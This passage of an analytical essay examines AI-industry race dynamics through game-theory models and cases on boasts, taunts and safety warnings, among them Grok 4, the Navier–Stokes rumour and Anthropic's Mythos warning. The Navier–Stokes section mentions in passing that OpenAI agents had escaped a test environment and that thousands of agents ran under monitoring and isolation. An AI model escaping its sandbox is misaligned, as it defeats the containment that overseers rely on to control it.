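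It is unclear how decisive the AI race is. Angelopoulos's remark that OpenAI and Anthropic soon match each other's releases suggests that a small product lead decides little. But a company that automated its own research first might gain a permanent lead, and executives who expect that would behave as if *m* were high.

### Unproven leads and proven ones

In both models, public knowledge means knowledge of the truth, which a boast does not provide. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, who said in October 1957 that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The Soviet leadership hoped the United States would think itself far behind and give up. The US Air Force did privately estimate that the Soviet Union was far ahead, but the United States responded by building faster. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and had learned that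 the Soviet Union had only 4. By 1965 it had more than 1,000.

Emery-Xu and colleagues think the bluff backfired because Khrushchev offered no proof. In their model, a competitor gambles if it knows only that it is weak, but competes less if it knows its rival is far ahead. They contrast the bluff with Sputnik, the satellite the Soviet Union launched that same month, which proved that the Soviet lead was real but small. President Eisenhower made the delayed American satellite project a priority again, and the United States reached orbit about four months after Sputnik.

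The explanation of the missile case is not entirely convincing. American officials who accepted the Air Force's estimate already believed they were far behind, with or without proof. They may have thought that catching up was worth the cost however large the gap, since a country still wants missiles even if its rival has more. An AI company might reason the same way if coming second still brings in a great deal of money.

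*Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race* (Kocourek, 2021) studies leads that a company can prove. In the model, two firms each need two breakthroughs to win a patent, and each continuously chooses how hard to work. A single measure of research difficulty combines the cost of effort, the firms' impatience and the value of the patent.

When both firms can see each other's progress and the difficulty is 0.2, Kocourek's equations imply that a firm with no breakthrough reduces its effort by 29% when its rival makes one, and that a firm that already has a breakthrough increases its effort by 36% when its rival draws level.

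Kocourek then lets firms keep a breakthrough secret or prove they have made it without revealing how. If the difficulty is above about 0.17, a successful firm reveals its breakthrough at once, because its rival is probably still stuck and will be discouraged. If the difficulty is below about 0.11, the firm never reveals it, because the rival will probably catch up soon and then work harder. Between those values, firms sometimes reveal their breakthroughs. Once one firm has revealed a breakthrough, the other keeps its own breakthrough secret.

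A later version of the study, by Kocourek and Kováč (2026), also identifies when revealing progress discourages a rival from continuing, according to Ding.

A more valuable prize lowers Kocourek's measure of difficulty, so firms competing for an enormous prize should keep quiet about real breakthroughs. Kim and Poggi (2025), in *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*, also find that very strong rewards for winning can discourage disclosure. The heads of AI companies say the prize is enormous, but they still boast. This may be because their boasts are mainly for investors and customers, or because the boasts contain little that a rival could use.

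### Why the models disagree

In all three models, competition is fiercest between close rivals. Armstrong and colleagues often find public knowledge dangerous because the slightest edge wins the race in their model. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, luck also affects who wins, so a firm gains less by cutting corners. Kocourek's model has no disasters, so his finding that firms do better when they can choose what to reveal concerns their profits and doesn't bear directly on safety.

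The timing of decisions also matters. In Armstrong's model, teams choose their safety level once, and what they know about each other can only affect that choice. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can change speed at any moment, and both risk a common disaster if capabilities outrun safety. If a firm's internal progress stays hidden until it deploys a model, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds. The firm is then more tempted to break a pattern of mutual restraint, so Fudenberg and Koh favour transparency about internal capabilities. An executive's claim of a lead provides some of that transparency only if the rival can check it.

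Few experiments have used human participants. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 participants play a two-person race. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half. Unsafe choices also earned players more immediately but raised their risk of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the session. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a one-in-five chance of being the last.

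The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people's general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. In an analysis they had not planned, the opponent's previous move was the most reliable predictor of a player's choice. In the two fullest models, the odds of an unsafe choice were 80% to 90% higher after an unsafe move by the opponent.

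Players who were behind also tended to take more risks than players who were ahead, but the evidence is weaker. After a round in which both had played safe, the effect of being ahead was barely significant in one of the two fullest models (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in the other (*p* = 0.113). The players saw each other's actual moves and could not boast. An unsafe round gained only half a step on a safe one, so players had little chance to fall hopelessly behind and give up.

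### Products announced before they are ready

Software companies have a longer record of announcing products they could not yet sell, a practice known as *vaporware*. *Vaporware, Suddenware, and Trueware* analyses an established firm that faces a possible entrant when neither is sure that a new product will find a market. The firm may falsely announce a product to keep the entrant out.

Bayus, Jain and Rao (2001) examined whether firms announce software early to deter entrants. Their sample covered 123 important software products introduced between 1985 and 1995 and announced beforehand. Of these, 47% arrived more than three months late. That is consistent with bluffing, but sincere firms also ship software late, so the delays alone don't show how many announcements were meant to deter anyone.

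Companies that make many announcements have a reputation to protect. Choi, Kristiansen and Nahm (2010), in *Vaporware*, show that this can make even a costless announcement partly informative about a product's quality.

Investors seem to give more weight to credible announcements. Prasad Mishra and Bhabra (2001), in *Assessing the economic worth of new product pre‐announcement signals*, compared announcements with share price movements and found that the stock market rewarded announcements backed by evidence and ignored those a firm could easily reverse. Rival AI companies understand the technology better than most investors do, so they should be at least as hard to bluff. But a rival can lose more than an investor by wrongly ignoring a claim, so it may respond even to one it thinks is probably false.

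### DeepSeek and OpenAI's release dates

On January 20, 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download. A week later Altman praised it on X, promised that OpenAI would "obviously deliver much better models" and said it would "pull up some releases". This is unusually direct evidence of a company speeding up in response to a rival, because the chief executive announced it himself. However, he was responding to a working product that his staff could test, rather than to a public statement. The same was true when he declared a "code red" at OpenAI in December 2025.

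It is harder to tell how much the schedule changed. OpenAI released its next reasoning model, o3-mini, on January 31, roughly when Altman had said it would. He had written on January 17, three days before R1 came out, that o3-mini would ship in about two weeks. In the same post he thanked the outside safety testers who had already tested it, so DeepSeek cannot have shortened that round of testing. Altman did not say which other releases he was bringing forward. The episode therefore shows an intention to move faster but provides no evidence either way about safety work on later models.

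In his post, Altman also boasted to DeepSeek and everyone else that OpenAI had better models nearly ready, which could encourage a competitor to hurry in turn.

### Grok 4 and Musk's forecasts

When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, Musk said that on academic questions it was "better than PhD level in every subject, no exceptions". The company published no safety report with the model. Researchers at competing companies objected publicly, as TechCrunch reported that month. Boaz Barak of OpenAI called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible", and Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the launch without safety documentation "reckless".

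Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. The missing report therefore does not prove that xAI skipped its tests, although outsiders could not judge how good they were. In August, after the criticism, xAI published a model card, which describes a model and its safety evaluations. The visible change in safety work was thus at xAI, the company that had boasted.

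There is no comparable evidence that Grok 4 made a rival hurry or cut its testing. OpenAI released GPT-5 four weeks after Grok 4, but Altman had already said in June that it would probably come that summer.

Musk's claims about future models have a poor record. In July 2024 he said xAI would have the world's most powerful AI "by every metric" by December. Grok 3, the model he had promised for that date, did not appear until February 2025. In August 2025 he said Grok 5 would be out by the end of the year, but it was still unreleased in September 2026.

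On November 10, 2026, Musk conceded that Grok 4.8, which xAI's successor had not yet released, was "not as good" as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. He also predicted that Grok 5 would overtake Opus 5.5 within two or three months, the International Business Times UK reported. The admission is easier to believe than the forecast because it could disappoint SpaceX's investors and so harm his interests. The forecast pleases those investors, and nobody can test it before January 2027.

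Competitors have good reason to discount Musk's dates, but they can't safely ignore them. In the example at the start of this section, B would speed up in response to a claimed one-month lead if it thought the claim was more than 42% likely to be true. A competitor that remembers the missed dates might well put the chance lower. But SpaceX has money and computing power, and a company that has been late several times can still catch up. There is no documented case of a rival changing its schedule or testing because of one of these forecasts.

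### The Navier–Stokes rumour

The clearest case of a company acting on news of a rival's progress is OpenAI's response to a rumour about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million prize. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI heard that someone had resolved two of them. It started work on all the open ones the same day, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026).

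OpenAI had been training a new model since August 28, and the model was doing far better than its predecessors on mathematical tests. The company says that both this improvement and the rumour inspired the effort. OpenAI might have tried the problems soon anyway, but the rumour probably explains why it began that day.

OpenAI's AI agents first settled an easier question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, the internal friction that smooths out motion. The company then moved agents from the other prize problems to the Navier–Stokes equations, which include viscosity. On September 5, about 88 hours after the first agents started, the agents proved that an initially smooth flow can develop a *singularity*, a point at which its speed grows without limit. The group that found the proof ran around 10,000 agents at once. The rumour therefore helped to start the broad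 effort, but OpenAI concentrated on Navier–Stokes because of its own early success with the Euler equations.

The rumour was also wrong about what had been solved. It concerned Levent Alpöge, a mathematician employed by Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematics professor at New York University. OpenAI believed the two had solved Navier–Stokes and hurried to match them. After finishing its own proof, it contacted them to offer a joint announcement, and then learned that they had solved a version of the Euler problem instead.

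This resembles Choi's model, in which a rival's success shows that a problem is easier than it looked. Buckmaster gives a different account. According to Scientific American, he alleged that rumours of the pair's method had reached OpenAI before it gave its model the problem. If so, OpenAI learned both that someone might have solved the problem and how to attack it. OpenAI denies the allegations and says its researchers and agents saw none of the pair's work before it was public, though it could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped train its models. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) treats the dispute as a test of whether scientists can trust AI companies' tools with unpublished work.

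OpenAI says that throughout the work it kept the same strict safeguards it uses in all its evaluations of frontier models, including monitoring the agents and isolating them. By that account, only the speed and direction of the research changed. OpenAI has not published details that would let outsiders check how well the safeguards worked. Their effectiveness matters because the company was running thousands of agents on a model still in training, less than two months after other OpenAI agents had escaped a test environment.

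## Taunts and personal rivalry

Unlike a boast, which at least claims something about the speaker's own technology, a taunt often gives a rival no information it could use. Musk's remark that Anthropic could never have won, for example, contained nothing about his own models or plans. Such a remark can still affect a company without changing its beliefs about its competitor. It can make the company's leaders care more about beating the speaker, and a third party can use it to set two companies against each other.

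### The effect of an insult on its target

*Trash-talking* (Yip, Schweitzer and Nurmohamed, 2018) reports six laboratory experiments at North American universities. Participants chatted online with a stranger and then, in most of the experiments, learned that they would compete against each other for a bonus of $1 or less. Before the contest, participants received messages that seemed to come from their opponent but were scripted by the researchers. Some were neutral, and others were boastful or insulting, such as "i'm going to beat you so bad".

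In the first experiment, 178 students had two minutes to drag on-screen sliders to exact positions, a task that takes effort but little skill. Those who had received taunts placed 5.57 sliders correctly on average, compared with 4.15 for those who had received neutral messages. The taunted students were also much more likely to see their opponent as a rival. In a second experiment, people who received taunts did better than people who received no message, so the earlier difference was not simply due to neutral messages making people relax.

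Most of the scripted messages mixed boasts with insults. The fourth experiment comes closest to isolating the effect of taunts, because its hostile messages contained only insults ("complete loser", "total clown"). These raised the average from 5.42 to 6.32 sliders when the two people were competing. Similar insults lowered it from 5.74 to 4.84 when they were on the same team. AI companies compete over products but also need to cooperate on some safety problems, so insults might speed up product work and hinder joint work on safety.

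Taunts also encouraged cheating. In the fifth experiment, 136 students unscrambled words and then marked their own answers, unaware that carbon paper had recorded what they wrote in the time allowed. Among the taunted students, 37% claimed more correct answers than they had earned, compared with 21% of the others. In another experiment, 19% of taunted participants gave up 15 cents of their own winnings to leave the opponent with nothing, while nobody in the neutral group did. Taunted participants were also less likely to solve a puzzle that required insight (37%, compared with 52% of the others).

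In a pilot study, people who imagined sending a taunt expected it to distract their opponent but not to motivate them. An executive who insults a rival company to unsettle it may therefore unintentionally lead the company to work faster.

In the two-company game, a taunt of this kind from B changes A's payoffs rather than its beliefs. If it makes beating B more satisfying, A gains more from rushing while B is careful, so A needs to be surer that B will be careful before being careful itself. A bitter enough taunt turns the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, in which no reassurance from B can make A careful. A company can correct a false boast by publishing the facts, but doing so may not do much to ease a rival's grudge.

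### Rivalry without taunts

*Whatever It Takes to Win* (Kilduff, Galinsky and colleagues, 2016) studied rivals with a shared history. It defines rivalry as a relationship that makes a contest's outcome matter more to a competitor than the prize alone would. Earlier research had found that rivalry grows between similar, closely matched competitors who meet often.

They first examined 2,788 matches in Serie A, Italy's top football league, and treated teams from the same city as rivals. Referees gave an average of 6.03 yellow cards in matches between rivals and 4.25 in other matches. Red cards, given for more serious offences, averaged 0.50 and 0.33 respectively. The differences remained after the researchers allowed for league position, attendance and how often each referee gave cards. Referees may still have been stricter in matches between rivals, though the researchers think referees' training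 makes this unlikely.

In an experiment, students at Ohio State University could earn an extra 40 cents by lying to a fictitious student at another university. Half of them lied when the other student was supposedly from the University of Michigan, Ohio State's great rival, but only 12% lied when the student was supposedly from one of two other universities.

In another experiment, 101 adults each played a car dealer who was selling equipment to a competitor and could exaggerate an existing offer. When the instructions described the buyer as an old rival, 56% were deceptive, compared with 33% when the buyer was a newcomer. The increase came mainly from hints and exaggeration, such as calling a low offer "very strong", while outright false figures were about equally common in both groups. If the same is true of executives, rivalry will make their public claims more misleading without necessarily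 making them false.

Rivalry also makes people take more risks, according to *Going for it on fourth down* (2018), which combined archival data with a laboratory experiment. This matters for the safety tradeoff because a company that shortens its testing is often taking a risk without breaking any rule.

Inflating a puzzle score for a dollar is very different from releasing an undertested model. Several of the trash-talking results, including the one on cheating, were only just statistically significant. The footballers had far more at stake, but they were acting in the heat of a match, while lawyers, safety staff and a board usually review a company's release decisions. Their review may weaken the effect of an insult, unless the insulted person can overrule them.

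### A provocateur between two companies

In the trash-talking experiments, the taunts seemed to come from the opponent. *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2012) considers provocation by a third person. It adds this person to the authors' earlier arms-race model, in which each side has a private cost of rushing, *d* is the loss from being the only careful side, and μ is the advantage of rushing alone. Rushing is a strategic complement if *d* is larger than μ and a strategic substitute if *d* is smaller. In the new version, some companies have costs so high that they are careful whatever their rival does.

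The provocateur belongs to company A's camp, knows A's cost and can only talk in public. He wants A to rush and B to hold back, and everyone knows this. It may seem odd that anyone would listen to him, but when speed is a complement his words can have an effect:

1. If A will rush anyway, or will be careful anyway, a provocation would only make B more aggressive. The provocateur therefore keeps quiet.
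2. He speaks only when A is wavering, meaning that A would be careful if left alone but would rush if it expected B to.
3. B understands this and takes the provocation as a sign that A is about to rush. B rushes too, unless its own cost is very high.
4. A expects B's response and rushes to avoid being left behind.

The provocateur's silence also does harm, because B infers from it that A is not one of the wavering companies, which would have been careful if left alone. B is therefore slightly more likely to rush than if there were no provocateur. Baliga and Sjöström compare this to the dog that did not bark in the Sherlock Holmes story.

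The table applies their equations to companies whose costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. In the first two rows μ is 0.2 and *d* is 0.6, and in the last two these values are swapped.

| Speed is a | Third person | A rushes | B rushes | Both are careful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complement | None | 33% | 33% | 44% |
| Complement | Provocateur | 44% | 38% | 36% |
| Substitute | None | 43% | 43% | 33% |
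| Substitute | Peacemaker | 36% | 46% | 34% |

The provocateur speaks in only about 10% of cases, but his presence leaves both companies worse off. Even the most reckless version of company A would prefer not to have him, because he makes company B more aggressive.

If speed is a substitute, someone who wants A to rush has no influence, because any message that made B more likely to rush would make A less likely to. Someone who wants A to be careful can succeed by signalling that A will back down. B then becomes bolder, and A backs down because it fears a race. In the example, this slightly raises the chance that both are careful, but Baliga and Sjöström cannot say in general whether such a message makes peace more likely.

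When speed is a complement, meaning that each company wants to move faster if its rival does, a peacemaker has no influence. He would call for calm in every situation, so the companies learn nothing from his appeals. This is discouraging for safety campaigners, but the result covers only appeals from people whose aims are known, not new evidence of danger.

In the model presented in *The strategy and technology of conflict*, a later article by the same two economists, actions are complements if conflict does little damage and moving first brings a large advantage, and substitutes otherwise. AI executives who expect the first company to automate research to stay ahead for good, and who think a disaster unlikely, would therefore be easy to provoke. Executives who fear a disaster more would be harder to provoke.

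A and B might try to agree to ignore the provocateur, but Aumann's objection also applies here, because either company would appeal for calm even if it planned to rush. A leader who does not hit back may also look weak. Baliga and Sjöström give the example of President Jimmy Carter, who lost the 1980 election partly because he failed to deal effectively with the Iranian hostage crisis. The head of an AI company might similarly worry about looking weak to staff and investors.

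The best candidates for provocateur in AI are people who favour one company and know what its leaders are thinking, such as a large investor or a senior employee who posts in public. Jensen Huang of Nvidia fits less well. He sells chips to many AI companies and probably gains when all of them speed up. He would therefore have a reason to provoke them all the time, and they would learn nothing from his provocations. According to TechRadar's *I wonder why Anthropic would go for something so clearly dishonest* (2026), Musk implied early in 2026 that ChatGPT was too unsafe to use. He competes with both OpenAI and Anthropic and might prefer both to slow down. Altman and Amodei make the decisions themselves, so the model does not cover their insults to each other.

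### Microsoft makes Google "dance"

Satya Nadella came close to the provocateur's role in an interview with The Verge on February 7, 2023. Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, had just put OpenAI's technology into its search engine, Bing. Nadella said he hoped Google would show that it could dance, and added, "I want people to know that we made them dance." Unlike the provocateur in the model, he openly invited Google to respond.

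Google had begun loosening its safety reviews before Nadella spoke. The New York Times reported in December 2022 that Google's management had declared a "code red" over ChatGPT. On January 20, 2023, the newspaper described an internal presentation in which Google planned to "recalibrate" the risk it would accept when releasing AI. The company had also created a fast-track review called the "Green Lane", through which it pressed the employees who check that products are fair and ethical to approve them sooner. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on February 6, the day before Nadella's interview.

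In March, two Google employees who reviewed AI products tried to stop the launch of the company's chatbot, Bard, because they believed it made inaccurate and dangerous statements, the New York Times reported. According to Bloomberg, the manager in charge of AI governance overruled a risk evaluation in which members of her team said Bard was not ready. She said she had passed the concerns to senior leaders, who decided that a limited, experimental launch was appropriate. Google opened Bard to the public on March 21.

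Nadella's remark could have added to the pressure in those six weeks. But ChatGPT's popularity and the threat to Google's search business had already led Google to change its reviews and announce a chatbot, and they are enough to explain the rest of its response. Sundar Pichai told Bloomberg in 2024 that one way to go wrong was "playing to someone else's dance music". A chief executive would probably say that whether or not the taunt had worked, so the dates are better evidence than his denial.

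### Altman and Amodei in 2026

Sam Altman and Dario Amodei run similar, closely matched companies that compete constantly, and rivalry grows under these conditions. They also have a personal history, since Amodei was a research leader at OpenAI until he and six colleagues left in December 2020. Kevin Roose described the split in The Atlantic in September 2026. According to a Chinese-language summary, 龙's *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*, Amodei had come to see Altman as a two-faced manipulator, and people who know both men say the two still despise each other.

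An early dispute at OpenAI was about racing. In 2017, when two other OpenAI leaders considered raising money by auctioning rights to the company's future AI to governments, Amodei objected in an email that this would intensify an arms race. OpenAI told The Atlantic that it had never considered selling such technology to any country.

Before February 2026, the companies seldom attacked each other by name in public. That month, Anthropic released four satirical commercials and paid millions of dollars to show some of them during the Super Bowl. *OpenAI vs. Anthropic Super Bowl ad clash* (Goldman, 2026) gives their headlines as "Deception", "Betrayal", "Treachery" and "Violation", and their slogan as "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude". The commercials did not name OpenAI, which had recently begun testing advertisements in ChatGPT. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, insisted that they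 were only about Anthropic.

Altman replied on X on February 4 that the commercials were funny but "clearly dishonest" and that Anthropic "serves an expensive product to rich people". He also accused the company of being "authoritarian", according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI is hoppin' mad about Anthropic's new Super Bowl TV ads* (2026). Later that month, at a summit in India, Prime Minister Narendra Modi invited the AI leaders on stage to join hands. Altman and Amodei only touched elbows, according to 量子位's *Altman与Dario闹掰内幕曝光，信息量巨大* (2026).

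Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in the same week as the argument over the commercials. Neither company could have trained and tested a new model in a few days, so the insults cannot explain why both had one ready. At most, the insults might have led a company to change the launch date of a finished model. A watchdog group alleged that OpenAI's release broke California's AI safety law, but nobody has shown that the commercials led any company to shorten its testing.

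The broader rivalry may well have made both companies move faster. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) suggests that the boom in generative AI might have come later without the rivalry. Murgia (2026) argues in *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?* that the split between the companies led to a "race-like dynamic". However, the companies would compete for customers, staff and investment even if their leaders were friends. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the speed comes from personal dislike, and even harder to tell how much comes from public insults.

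The next major quarrel was about who should control AI. On November 25, Axios reported that executives at rival companies were objecting to a view it described as common inside Anthropic, that humanity should hand some decisions to superintelligent AI. Amodei replied on X the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he accused "some AI CEOs" of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" and of repeating slogans about human control. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, sided with him against the slogans.

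This quarrel had more to do with safety than the one over advertising, and each side presented itself as the better guardian of human control. It led to no known change in either company's safeguards or release dates. A taunt could push executives towards caution if they compete to look careful, but looking careful in public is much easier than doing extra testing.

### Rivals as critics

Public criticism from a competitor can also raise standards. Competitors understand the technology, have a motive to look for faults and can reach a large audience. In the best example, xAI published a model card for Grok 4 only after researchers at competing companies had complained that there was no safety report. The timing does not prove that the criticism prompted the release, but the critics had identified a missing document that xAI could supply.

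The Super Bowl commercials also drew a public promise from OpenAI. Altman wrote that OpenAI's main principle for advertising ruled out what the commercials showed, and that the company "would obviously never run ads in the way Anthropic" had depicted. Customers can now hold OpenAI to that statement. Criticism of a company's testing could lead it to make a similar promise about safety.

In November, Amodei responded to criticism by explaining his position in more detail. He called handing government to AI "a terrible idea" but had mixed views on letting AI complete whole tasks, such as designing a cancer drug or writing software. He also said companies might need to limit how autonomously AI builds the next AI systems, and to slow or stop some uses so that people could adapt to job losses. A rival could ask Anthropic whether it follows such limits, although Amodei did not say what they should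 be or when they should apply.

Insults without a specific complaint are less useful. If someone dismisses a company's warnings as "fear-based marketing", the company can't answer by publishing a missing test result. Critics also gain when customers distrust a competitor, and the car-dealer experiment suggests that rivalry would tempt them to exaggerate. Outsiders therefore have most reason to listen when a critic points to something they can check.

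## Safety warnings that reveal progress

Rivals can learn much more from a safety warning than from a taunt. A company that announces that its unreleased model is dangerous also tells competitors that it can build one.

### The Mythos warning

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

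Anthropic said it did not plan to make the model generally available. It gave access to eleven launch partners, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so they could fix flaws before attackers found them. It also promised up to $100 million in free use of the model.

Two weeks later, on the podcast *Core Memory*, Altman called this "fear-based marketing". Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* quotes him comparing Anthropic to someone who builds a bomb and then offers to "sell you a bomb shelter for $100 million". Anthropic's announcement offered $100 million in free credit, although partners would have to pay for the model after the preview. Altman may also have been referring to more than Mythos. Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* connects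 his remark with Amodei's warning, made at about the same time, of a "serious employment crisis".

By then OpenAI had already expanded its own programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, which gives security workers who prove their identity access to models with fewer restrictions. On April 14, a week after Anthropic's warning, OpenAI opened the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Those in the highest tiers could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses fewer requests for security work, according to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026).

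The warning may not have prompted the expansion. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced the programme on February 5, two months before the warning. In the April post, OpenAI does not mention Mythos and explains the expansion as preparation for "increasingly more capable models" that it expected to release over the next few months. However, OpenAI might not have named a competitor even if the competitor had influenced it.

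The timing of OpenAI's next model is also inconclusive. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 a little over two weeks after the warning, according to its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), which dates the release to two weeks before May 7. OpenAI could not have trained the model in that time, but it could have brought the launch forward. In a paper that opens with this episode, Ding concludes that public records cannot establish whether Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule.

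### How a true warning can speed up a rival

In Ding's model, a warning could have this effect even if everyone believes it. Company A tests its AI system and privately learns whether there is proof of a dangerous capability. It also knows whether its research is at an advanced stage. Advanced projects find such proof more often, but less advanced ones sometimes find it too.

If A has proof, it can publish a warning or stay silent. A warning proves the danger is real but contains nothing about how advanced A is. Outside defenders respond by repairing the vulnerable software. A's rival, company B, then either keeps to its schedule or makes its next research investment sooner, for example by starting a training run early.

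A warning confirms the danger, which makes rushing riskier for B, but it also makes B more confident that A is advanced. Ding assumes that B has more reason to hurry if A is advanced, because B can still catch up. In Ding's numerical example, B gains 10 from speeding up if A is advanced and nothing if it is not. B also loses 3 by speeding up, plus another 3 if the danger is real. After a warning, B therefore expects a net gain from speeding up only if it thinks the chance that A is advanced is above 60%.

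In the same example, A finds a danger in 20% of projects. A is advanced in 70% of those cases and in 10% of the others. Before hearing any news, B would lose 1.4 on average by speeding up, so it keeps to its schedule. If someone published one of A's findings of danger at random, B would put the chance that A is advanced at 70% and would speed up.

However, A decides which findings to publish. An advanced A loses 3 from pursuit and a less advanced A loses only 1, because the advanced company has a more valuable lead. A also loses something by preparing a warning, since it has to check the evidence and remove details that would help attackers. This loss is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 12. Warning gives A a benefit *b*, which combines its own gain from a lower risk of accident with any outside reward for speaking up. A warns only if *b* exceeds the loss from preparation plus the expected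 loss from pursuit. Advanced companies therefore stay silent more often than less advanced ones with the same evidence.

Suppose *b* is 4. If B never responded to warnings, both kinds of company would warn equally often. B would put the chance that A is advanced at 70% and would want to respond every time. If B always responded, an advanced company would warn only when preparation cost less than 1, and a less advanced one when it cost less than 3. About 44% of warnings would come from advanced companies, too few for responding to be worthwhile.

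In equilibrium, B speeds up after 60.6% of warnings. Advanced companies publish 18.2% of their dangerous findings and less advanced companies publish 28.3%, so exactly 60% of warnings come from advanced companies, which makes B indifferent between its two options. Ding gets similar results when B's randomness, which may look artificial, is replaced by differences in how much it costs rivals to speed up.

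### When warnings make an accident more likely

Ding assumes that an industry-wide accident would hurt both companies. When a danger exists, the defenders' repairs lower the probability of an accident by 3 percentage points and pursuit raises it by 4. Warnings therefore reduce the risk overall only if fewer than three-quarters of them trigger pursuit.

With a return of 4, the average warning lowers the risk by about 0.58 percentage points. A issues a warning in 4.24% of all projects, so the overall risk falls by 0.0244 points. With a return of 7, every warning triggers pursuit and raises the risk by one point. Warnings are more common in this case, at 7.67% of projects, so the overall risk rises by 0.0767 points. Both changes are small compared with the 3.6% risk without any warnings.

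The table applies Ding's formulas to several levels of outside reward. The last row adds a confidential channel.

| Return to A from warning | Part that is outside reward | Projects with a public warning | Public warnings that trigger pursuit | Change in accident probability, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0 | 0.8% | 11.4% | −0.0202 |
| 2.475 | 1.725 | 2.6% | 37.5% | −0.0394 |
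| 4 | 3.25 | 4.2% | 60.6% | −0.0244 |
| 7 | 6.25 | 7.7% | 100% | +0.0767 |
| 4, with a confidential channel | 3.25 | 4.9% | 8.3% | −0.1593 |

An outside reward might be a subsidy, good publicity or lenient treatment by a regulator. A moderate reward improves safety here because A ignores the harm an accident would do to others, and so would warn too rarely without one. Above 1.725, increasing the reward causes more harm through pursuit than the extra warnings prevent.

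An official who monitored only the published warnings could easily miss this. As the return rises from 0.75 to 4, every warning remains true and 60% still come from advanced companies. Only B's response changes, because B speeds up just often enough to keep some of the newly rewarded advanced companies silent.

### Confidential warnings

Suppose A can instead tell defenders privately, without B finding out. The private report reaches fewer defenders and lowers the probability of an accident by 2 points, compared with 3 for a public warning. A's return falls only from 4 to 3.75, because Ding gives both kinds of report the same outside reward.

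An advanced company thus gives up 0.25 to keep its finding from B, which is worthwhile if the chance of pursuit is more than one in twelve, since the company would lose 3 if B pursued it. If more than one in twelve public warnings led to pursuit, every advanced company would report privately, and B would have no reason to pursue the less advanced companies that still warned in public. If fewer did, no company would report privately, and B would want to respond to every warning. The rate of pursuit therefore settles at one in twelve, or 8.3%.

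Advanced companies then make about a third of their reports privately, while less advanced companies always report in public. The total number of reports rises, and the reduction in accident probability is more than six times as large as with public warnings alone. With only the narrow private channel, Ding's formulas would give a reduction of 0.125 points, so in this example the two channels work better together than either does alone.

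A law that forced A to publish every dangerous finding would have the opposite effect. B would know that A had withheld nothing, would put the chance that A is advanced at 70%, and would always speed up. With Ding's figures, the probability of an accident would rise by 0.2 points. Better defences could reverse that result, because it depends on pursuit adding 4 points of risk while repairs remove only 3.

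### Why unrewarded warnings lower the risk

In Ding's model, voluntary warnings always make an accident less likely if A gets no outside reward for them. The proof depends on what A stands to lose. Let *L* be A's loss in an accident, σ the reduction in risk from the defenders' work, *d* the increase from pursuit, *x* the chance that a warning triggers pursuit, *k* the cost of preparing the warning and *J* A's commercial loss if B pursues. A warns only if

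*L*(σ − *dx*) ≥ *k* + *Jx*.

The right-hand side is positive except in the rare case where warning costs nothing, so σ must be greater than *dx*, which means the repairs remove more risk than the expected pursuit adds. In other words, a company that would suffer in the accident has no reason to issue a warning that makes the accident more likely.

This reasoning holds only if A shares in any harm its warning causes. If the repairs mainly protected A's own customers while rivals' pursuit mainly endangered other people, A might issue a warning that did more harm than good.

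It also matters that the warning does not advertise A's technology, because direct claims about capability can attract customers and investors, giving A a reason to speak that is unrelated to safety. B would also no longer have to guess how advanced A is. With Ding's figures, an advanced company that revealed its progress would lose 3 because its rival would certainly pursue it, and would gain 0.75 from the safety benefit. It would therefore stay silent unless it expected some other gain.

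A's lead must also be small enough for B to close. Otherwise A might publish a warning to discourage B, and its willingness to give something up to publish it would no longer be good evidence that the warning improved safety.

Even where these assumptions hold, the result covers only the warnings that companies choose to give. In the example without rewards, they publish about 4% of their dangerous findings. There is also an equilibrium in which nobody warns, because B would take any warning as a sign that A was advanced and speed up. Ding considers this equilibrium fragile because less advanced companies have the most to gain from warning, so B should suspect that an unexpected warning came from one of them.

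### Warnings that a rival distrusts

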